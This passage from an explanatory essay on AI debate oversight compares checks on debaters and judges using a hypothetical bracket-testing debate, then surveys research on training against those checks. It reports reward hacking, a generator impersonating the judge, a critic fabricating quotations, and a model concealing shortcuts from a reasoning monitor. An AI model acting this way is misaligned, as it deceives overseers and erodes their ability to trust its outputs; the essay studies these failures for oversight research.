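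| Proportion | The overseer, with the judge's credences and engineers' estimates of each test's strength | Fail. The judge is at 90%, and the quoted tests support 73%. | Either, if the estimates are wrong | Trained judgement, then arithmetic |
| Presentation swap | An experimenter, with hundreds of judges and a plain version of turn 5 | Fail. Fewer judges approve without the jargon. | False pass, when there are too few judges or opposite effects cancel out | Experiment over many verdicts |
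| Omission | A third party, with the report | Fail. Neither debater mentioned test 5. | False pass, when the checker also misses it | Trained annotators, or mechanical if the report lists its tests |
| Source reliance | The judge, then a third party with the quotations | Fail. Without the defender's word, the judge could not approve the bracket. | False pass, when judges misreport what moved them | Trained annotators |

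The quotation check cannot detect that page 31 is a favourable choice. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) suggests exposing such choices with an adversary who quotes evidence against the claim, as the opponent does with test 4. But it warns that statistical claims need a stronger protocol. "The bracket passes most of its tests" is a statistical claim, and one quotation from each side does not show how many tests there were.

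To apply Walton's critical questions, an annotator first identifies turn 3 as an argument from expert opinion, which has six. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI agents' reasoning, measures coverage as the number of questions answered divided by the number that apply. The defender has described Osei's expertise and field, but has not given Osei's exact words or any evidence for them. Nobody has asked whether Osei is honest or whether other metallurgists agree. Coverage is two out of six. Under Walton's rules, the missing evidence is enough to defeat the argument because the opponent asked for it.

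Annotators often disagree about which questions matter. In *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025), journalists and fact-checkers rated almost 5,000 critical questions about real arguments, judging 61% useful, 23% unlikely to challenge the argument and 16% invalid. Agreement between two annotators, corrected for chance, reached only 0.54 after three rounds of work on the guidelines. Models that labelled questions without human-labelled ones for comparison agreed with people at no more than 0.1, but those models, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are well behind current ones. A checker who demanded an answer to every question would mark debaters down for ignoring pointless ones.

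The commitment check detects the defender's retreat from "twice that load" to "its rated load". Software that looks only for contradictions would miss it, because a bracket that carries twice its rated load also carries its rated load. The log has to record that the opponent challenged the first claim and that the defender neither supported nor withdrew it.

Outright contradictions are easier to find. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 250 conversations in which a speaker contradicted an earlier turn and 250 in which nobody did. When GPT-5 judged each conversation as a whole, it missed about 13% of the contradictions and wrongly flagged about 8% of the consistent conversations. When it compared separate claims with a list of earlier ones, it missed 85% of the contradictions. One reason is that separate claims can lack the context needed to compare them. For example,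 two claims about where someone's brother lives conflict only if they concern the same brother. A log should therefore keep the surrounding words with each claim. The choice of model also matters, since the small model Llama-3.1-8B flagged 88% of the consistent conversations.

The first round satisfies the proportion check, because three passes and one failure support exactly 73%. Nobody reports another test after that, but the judge's odds rise by a factor of 1.5 in the second round and 2.25 in the third, or about 3.4 in total. Osei's opinion could justify most of this increase if Osei had run separate tests and the opinion had a likelihood ratio of 3. If Osei only read about the tests on pages 31 and 88, the ratio is 1. The overseer cannot tell which is true, because the defender never answered the question.

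The largest unexplained rise came in the round with the jargon. The second sentence of turn 5 means that the first three brackets did not bend permanently, which the judge had known since turn 1. To measure the jargon's effect, an experimenter could change only the style of turn 5, as Liu and colleagues changed only style in their jargon condition. If 400 people read the original debate and 400 read a version with a plain turn 5, and 60% of the first group but 50% of the second approved the bracket, the jargon probably swayed some of the first group. Nobody could tell from this whether it also swayed the judge in this debate.

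The experimenter should also reverse the speaking order, in case judges favour whoever speaks first. AI judges would make the swap cheaper, but *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models, which score answers during training, favoured jargon much more than people did. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with padded versions of them. Three models preferred the longer version, Claude preferred the shorter one and GPT-4o was nearly neutral.

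In the omission check, the third party has to find test 5 but can ignore test 4, which the opponent caught. Showing test 5 to a judge at 73% should bring them down to 57%. Finding it may be difficult, especially for a model. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on reviewing answer keys with planted errors. The models spotted wrong additions six to seven times as often as missing items. After subtracting the rate at which models objected to flawless keys, the detection rate was 30 percentage points for additions and 9 for omissions, and the second figure could be due to chance. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that earlier models did poorly even at noticing plain deletions, but did not test whether they could notice missing evidence.

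The models Chen and colleagues tested were better at judging items one at a time than at writing out a whole set. A third party could therefore ask whether each of the 200 pages reports a load test, instead of asking what the debaters left out. However, the models had to answer without reasoning first, and on one task reasoning closed the gap, so a stronger checker may not need this method.

For source reliance, the judge lists the reasons behind the verdict: the four tests, Osei's opinion and the defender's assurance that nothing else in the report counts against the bracket. Only the tests have supporting quotations. Without the other two reasons, the judge returns to 73%, which is too low for approval. The opponent's silence about the assurance in turn 8 is not evidence for it, because the opponent had missed page 163.

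Automatic checkers often disagree about which claims lack support. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* tested three of them on 300 cited sentences. The checkers mostly agreed on which sentences had support, but when one flagged a sentence as unsupported, another accepted it 60 to 80% of the time. Strict checkers recognised only a quarter of the claims that people had confirmed as supported, so many of the claims they flag may have support.

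### When the checks disagree

The defender could instead have quoted page 31, acknowledged test 4 when the opponent raised it and said nothing more. Every quotation would have been accurate, every critical question would have been answered and no claim would have changed. The judge could still have ended at 90% when the quoted tests supported only 73%.

Judges do become overconfident in this way. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the two answers changed places, and that in 25% of cases it was more than 98% confident despite the reversal.

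The transcript checks apply to the speeches and the proportion check applies to the judge, so the defender can pass even if the judge fails. The overseer then has no reason to penalise the defender, but can replace the judge's 90% with 73% and withhold approval. Even 73% is too high because test 5 is still missing, which only the omission check can reveal.

The opposite conflict arises in the original debate if the bracket is sound, perhaps because the laboratory mounted it badly in tests 4 and 5 and did not record the mistake. The judge then made the right decision even though six checks failed. A careful judge who had seen all five tests would have given the bracket a 57% chance of being sound and wrongly rejected it. The judge in the transcript also does better on Michael and colleagues' logarithmic score, with −0.15 against −0.81 for the careful judge.

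The careful judge does better over many such cases. If 40% of brackets are sound before testing, then 57% of those with three passes and two failures are sound. For these brackets, a judge who always answered 90% would score −1.51 on average, and one who always answered 57% would score −0.99. The judge in the transcript was lucky. Because the overseer does not know whether the bracket is sound, they should act on the failed checks, even though this will sometimes mean rejecting a sound bracket.

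### Veto, score or warning

Under a veto, the overseer sets the verdict aside if any check fails. This makes it hard for a violation to get through, but each of the seven checks is another opportunity for a false alarm. If each check wrongly fails a sound debate 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, the veto rejects

1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30%

of sound debates.

With a score, the overseer counts the failures and rejects the verdict only if there are enough of them. If rejection requires at least two failures, the false-alarm rate falls to about 4%, again assuming independence. However, a debate with one decisive fault, such as an invented test result, could then pass.

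The errors are unlikely to be independent, partly because one event can affect several checks. The unanswered question about Osei counted against the defender on critical questions, proportion and source reliance. An honest defender who ran out of space to answer it could fail all three.

The checkers may also make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected of independent judges with similar accuracy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten AI judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and reports that changing the model family, the prompt style or the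 training seed did not eliminate shared errors. Both studies gave every model the same task, so errors on seven different checks may overlap less. But if one model carries out all seven, a single misreading of the transcript could affect several results.

The table shows how much the overlap could matter when each check has a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Rule | Sound debates rejected if errors are independent | Possible range if they are not |
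|---|---|---|
| Veto after one failure | 30% | 5% to 35% |
| Rejection after two failures | 4% | 0% to 17.5% |

Overlap between checks lowers the false-alarm rate of a veto but can raise the false-alarm rate of a score, because one mistake can then produce both failures. The overseer can reduce this problem by counting distinct faults instead of failed checks, so that the unanswered question about Osei counts once. Overlap also makes false passes more likely, since a violation that one check misses is more likely to get past the others.

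Michael and colleagues decided not to tell judges to penalise every exposed lie as heavily as possible, because honest debaters make mistakes and it can be hard to establish whether someone lied. These are also reasons against a strict veto. In 8% of the debates that their judges got wrong, the judge had discovered that the honest debater had said something false.

An overseer could test each check on debates known to be sound before giving it a veto. Chen and colleagues did something similar with model-written tests for computer programs, discarding any set of tests that rejected a program known to be correct. This cut the share of correct programs that the tests rejected from 58–92% to at most 5%, but left only 5–39% of the sets.

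The overseer can also pass the results to the judge as a warning and ask for a new credence. A false alarm then does not automatically overturn a sound verdict, because the judge can look at the evidence and dismiss the warning. But an inattentive judge might ignore the warning, and an anxious one might abandon a good verdict at any sign of trouble. The overseer should therefore give the judge the missing fact to weigh, such as "The bracket also broke in test 5 (page 163)", and not just report that the debate failed the omission check.

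The overseer can use different rules for different checks. A veto suits the quotation check, because software seldom rejects an exact quotation and an invented one can decide a debate. Omissions and unsupported claims are better handled with warnings, which give the judge something relevant to consider. The result of a presentation swap is a better reason to require plain language in future debates than to overturn one verdict.

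### Marking a single critique

The same checks apply when a critic writes one objection to an answer and nobody replies. Suppose the answer is that the bracket is sound, and the critic writes: "From page 88: 'The bracket broke at 90% of its rated load.' This alloy also weakens with age." The quotation passes, but the judge has only the critic's word for the remark about the alloy. The commitment check is of little use because the critic speaks only once, which leaves few statements to compare. The critic has left out tests 1 to 3. A judge who relies on the quotation alone lowers their confidence that the bracket is sound from 40% to 25%, although the full record supports 57%.

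No opponent has a reason to correct this, so the third party has to look for evidence for the answer as well as against it. An annotator can put the critical questions to the critique, but an unanswered question may mean only that the critic ran out of space. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words to stop the critic from winning by length, and acknowledge that the limit also kept it from explaining some objections clearly. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, longer critiques covered more of the faults in a program but were also more likely to include invented bugs and trivial complaints.

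Source reliance is probably the most important check on a critique, because a critique can make a judge less careful. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the solution itself. The three judges that benefited from a critic had done this in 78 to 100% of cases, whether or not they had a critic. The judge gpt-oss-20B had done it in 67 to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16 to 31% with one. An overseer can measure this rate on a sample of the judge's explanations before relying on critiques.

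Elasky and colleagues' judges did only slightly worse without replies, but they could see the whole problem. The judge in the bracket debate cannot search the report, so a third party needs to search it before the judge relies on a single critique.

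## What happens when debaters are trained against the checks

Researchers usually measure a check's error rates on debaters who aren't rewarded for passing it. Once debaters are rewarded for passing, training favours any argument that passes, including those that violate the criterion the check is meant to enforce. AI researchers call this reward hacking.

Suppose 20% of the speeches defending brackets mislead the judge about the engineering report. Nine in ten of these misquote the report, and the rest quote it accurately but selectively. A quotation check catches 95% of the misquotations and none of the selective quotations. Developers discard every speech that fails, train the defender to produce speeches like those that pass, in the same proportions, and then repeat the process.

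| Rounds of training | Speeches that mislead | Misleading speeches that pass the check | Speeches that the check flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 14.5% | 17% |
| 1 | 3.5% | 71% | 1% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 98% | 0.05% |

The check has made the defender more honest, but its results no longer show how honest the defender is. After two rounds, the check flags one speech in 2,000, although one in 40 is misleading. If selective quotation wins more debates than fair quotation, rewarding the defender for winning would make selective quotation more common again.

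### Four uses of a check

How quickly a check wears out depends on what developers do with its results.

| Use | In the bracket debate | Pressure on the check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The defender earns reward for each speech that passes. | Strongest, because every update favours whatever passes |
| Filter on training data | Developers discard speeches that fail and train on the rest. | Weaker, because each round can only select tricks that the defender already uses |
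| Aid to the judge | The judge sees the result before giving a verdict. | None if nobody trains on the verdict. Otherwise like a reward, to the extent that the judge heeds the result |
| Held-out audit | A third party checks a sample of debates, and the results stay out of training. | None, until developers use the results to choose between models |

The exception in the last row is easy to overlook. Suppose developers audit 20 versions of a debater on 100 debates each, and every version misleads the judge in 10% of debates on average. By chance, the version with the fewest violations in its audit will typically have only about five. Developers who release that version should audit it again on new debates.

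Selecting the answer that a judge scores highest can defeat a check even without training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, had a model write 50 answers to each question and calculated the effect of keeping only the one that a weaker judge scored highest. On ten programming questions, as the number of answers to choose from grew, the judge became more likely to accept the chosen answer, but that answer became less likely to be right. Adding a critic removed this effect. On a set of visual puzzles, however, selection by the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

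### Training a generator and a critic

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported on a long training run in which the judge's verdict was the reward. They used one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both generator and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about two-thirds of the problems on its own and stayed the same throughout. For comparison, they trained one generator with the same judge but no critic, and another on the reference answers.

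| Source of the reward | Generator's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The 2.1-point lead is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they overstated its certainty by treating several answers to the same problem as independent.

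The larger difference came after accuracy peaked. The generator's accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, but without one it fell while the reward kept rising. An overseer without reference answers cannot see when accuracy peaks and so does not know when to stop training.

The judge also remained more reliable with a critic. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If the judge accepts a right answers and b wrong ones, and rejects c right answers and d wrong ones, the coefficient is

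(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d))

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of these and 10 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.63. If training teaches the generator to write more convincingly, the judge might accept 69 right solutions and 25 wrong ones. The generator's reward would rise from 75 acceptances to 94, but the coefficient would fall to 0.29. In the experiment, the coefficient declined steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with one.

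Without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or the absent critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the generator did not learn to impersonate them, but it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

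Tricks like this may spread quickly because they work on almost any question. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same across questions, whereas a mathematical method helps with only some problems.

Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions sped up reward hacking. Making the generator write short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, lowered its peak accuracy and worsened the later decline.

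It is unclear whether developers need to train the critic too. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, using a fixed critic during training worked no better than using no critic. Arcadia Alignment found that selecting the strongest critiques as well as the strongest answers did not significantly improve accuracy. Selection from a small pool may apply too little pressure to show the benefit, since a fixed critic might fail only after the generator has learned to get past it.

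### When the critic misleads the judge

Training also rewarded the critic for winning. In preliminary runs, long critiques won almost every debate and made the generator's accuracy collapse. Limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words prevented the collapse but reduced clarity somewhat. At 150 words, the critic still used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated, but the generator's accuracy remained stable.

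Telling the critic to be honest had no lasting effect. One version of its prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions, while another told it to present the strongest evidence against them. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did under either prompt. It pointed out steps the generator had skipped, but also quibbled over the wording of problems.

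The critic behaved worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. It often invented quotations from the generator's solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Giving the generator a rebuttal made the judge focus more on the mathematics and brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the stronger judge and no rebuttal, even though the generator shouted back in capital letters.

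In a blog post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues say they can tolerate some of this because, after training, developers keep only the generator's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. The critic is like a determined defence lawyer, and it may lie as long as the generator learns to give correct answers. The critic could therefore persuade the judge illegitimately while the training still works. This reasoning does not help the judge of a single bracket, who has to act on the verdict and may reject a sound part because of an invented quotation.

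Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of another team that ran a similar experiment on easier mathematics problems. In that experiment, the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the generator could not reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. A stronger judge did the same, though more slowly. The generator's accuracy still kept rising, perhaps because better solutions were still more likely to be accepted.

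Kenton and colleagues point out that the other team restricted its model's reasoning because the model could already solve most of the problems. In their own experiment, Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models. They also limited the length of critiques, and without that limit their critic exploited the judge too. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which protected the judge.

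A critic that can tell right solutions from wrong ones may also struggle to convince the judge. When Kenton and colleagues used reference answers to train a critic to label solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its verdicts too erratic for the critic to learn from.

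### Making the judge commit first

One way to protect the judge is to have it form its own view before it considers anyone else's. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested this with small models and school mathematics problems. A model answered the problems, judged its own answers, and then trained on its own verdicts. The answer format left it little room to reason, so about 20% of its answers were right. Training left that figure unchanged but raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%. Zhou detected this gap with a held-out audit, which compared the answers with reference answers that neither the model nor the judge saw.

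Requiring three judges from different model families to agree did not solve the problem, as the panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training. A judge told to recompute the answer and reject the proposed one if uncertain still accepted 72%. But when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could see the proposed answer throughout.

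This works because a judge who commits to its own answer independently, and accepts only exact matches, can pass a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. If the judge solves a share s of such problems, its false-pass rate is at most 1 − s. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems when it could reason, so the limit was 7%. The protection also lasted when Zhou used this kind of verdict as the training reward. The judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer and accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

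These judges could solve the problems themselves, but people want debate for problems the judge cannot solve. On programming tasks, committing first made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that can match exactly, and Zhou did not test it in debates.

The judge of the bracket cannot work out the answer before hearing the debaters, but could write down how many independent load tests approval requires and how much each pass or failure should count. The defender would then find it harder to talk the judge into accepting weaker evidence. No experiment has tested whether committing to a standard in advance protects judges from trained debaters.

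### Penalising what a debater admits

A check that penalises visible faults can teach a model to hide them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example from outside debate. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. By the end of the run, terms related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in that reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions had risen by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention had grown from 11.2% to 36.4%.

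If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the number left unmentioned increased from 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen an improvement. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

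The commitment check could have a similar effect on debaters if it penalises open withdrawals, so it should penalise them less than silent retreats that show up in the log. The analogy is imperfect because a debater has an opponent who gains by pointing out a silent retreat, while the model in Google's run had no such opponent.

### Which checks should last

No experiment in this literature has trained debaters against the full set of checks that an overseer might run on the bracket debate, so predictions of how long each check would keep working under such training are mostly inference. A check that compares the speech with something the debater cannot alter, such as the engineering report or a new laboratory test, should keep working longer than one that scores how reasonable the speech seems, because the debater controls everything that score depends on.

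| Check | What training would probably teach the debater | Expected resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Quote accurately but selectively | High, for invented quotations only |
| Omission, using a fixed list of what to disclose | Leave out evidence of kinds not on the list | High, for listed evidence only |
| Source reliance | Attach a genuine but barely relevant quotation to every claim | Moderate |
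| Commitments | Speak vaguely, or lie consistently | Moderate |
| Critical questions | Give answers that sound complete | Low, unless someone checks the answers against the source |
| Score for style or apparent reasonableness | Sound careful and fair | Lowest |

The experiments give some support to both ends of this ranking. In the experiments by Zhou and by Kenton and colleagues, judges scored how convincing a solution seemed, and training raised their approval without a matching rise in accuracy. At the other end, the invented quotations were attributed to a solution in the transcript, so software could have checked them against it and removed them, but Kenton and colleagues did not try this.

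The word limit comes closest to a direct test of a mechanical check under training. Software can count words without error, and the limit stopped the critic from winning by length, but the critic relied on emphasis instead. A quotation check would probably push debaters towards selective quotation in the same way.

Mechanical checks can also have gaps. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a model trained strongly against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws unless something else in the training prevents this. For example, if software checks only the quotations a debater marks, training would reward the debater for leaving its invented quotations unmarked. Developers could close this gap by removing unmarked quotations, but they would have to notice it first.

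The proportion check corrects the judge instead of scoring the debater. Suppose the overseer replaces the judge's credence with one calculated from the verified load tests and uses that as the reward. Jargon and flattery would then earn nothing, but a debater could still gain as much as before by choosing favourable tests, so the overseer would also need an omission check.

An overseer could use the source-based checks as rewards and keep the more subjective ones for held-out audits, where debaters cannot learn to satisfy them. Researchers would still need to remeasure the source-based checks' error rates after each round of training. They could have the trained debater argue for answers known to be wrong and count how many of its violations the checks miss. Violations that people plant by hand may no longer resemble the ones the debater has learned to commit.
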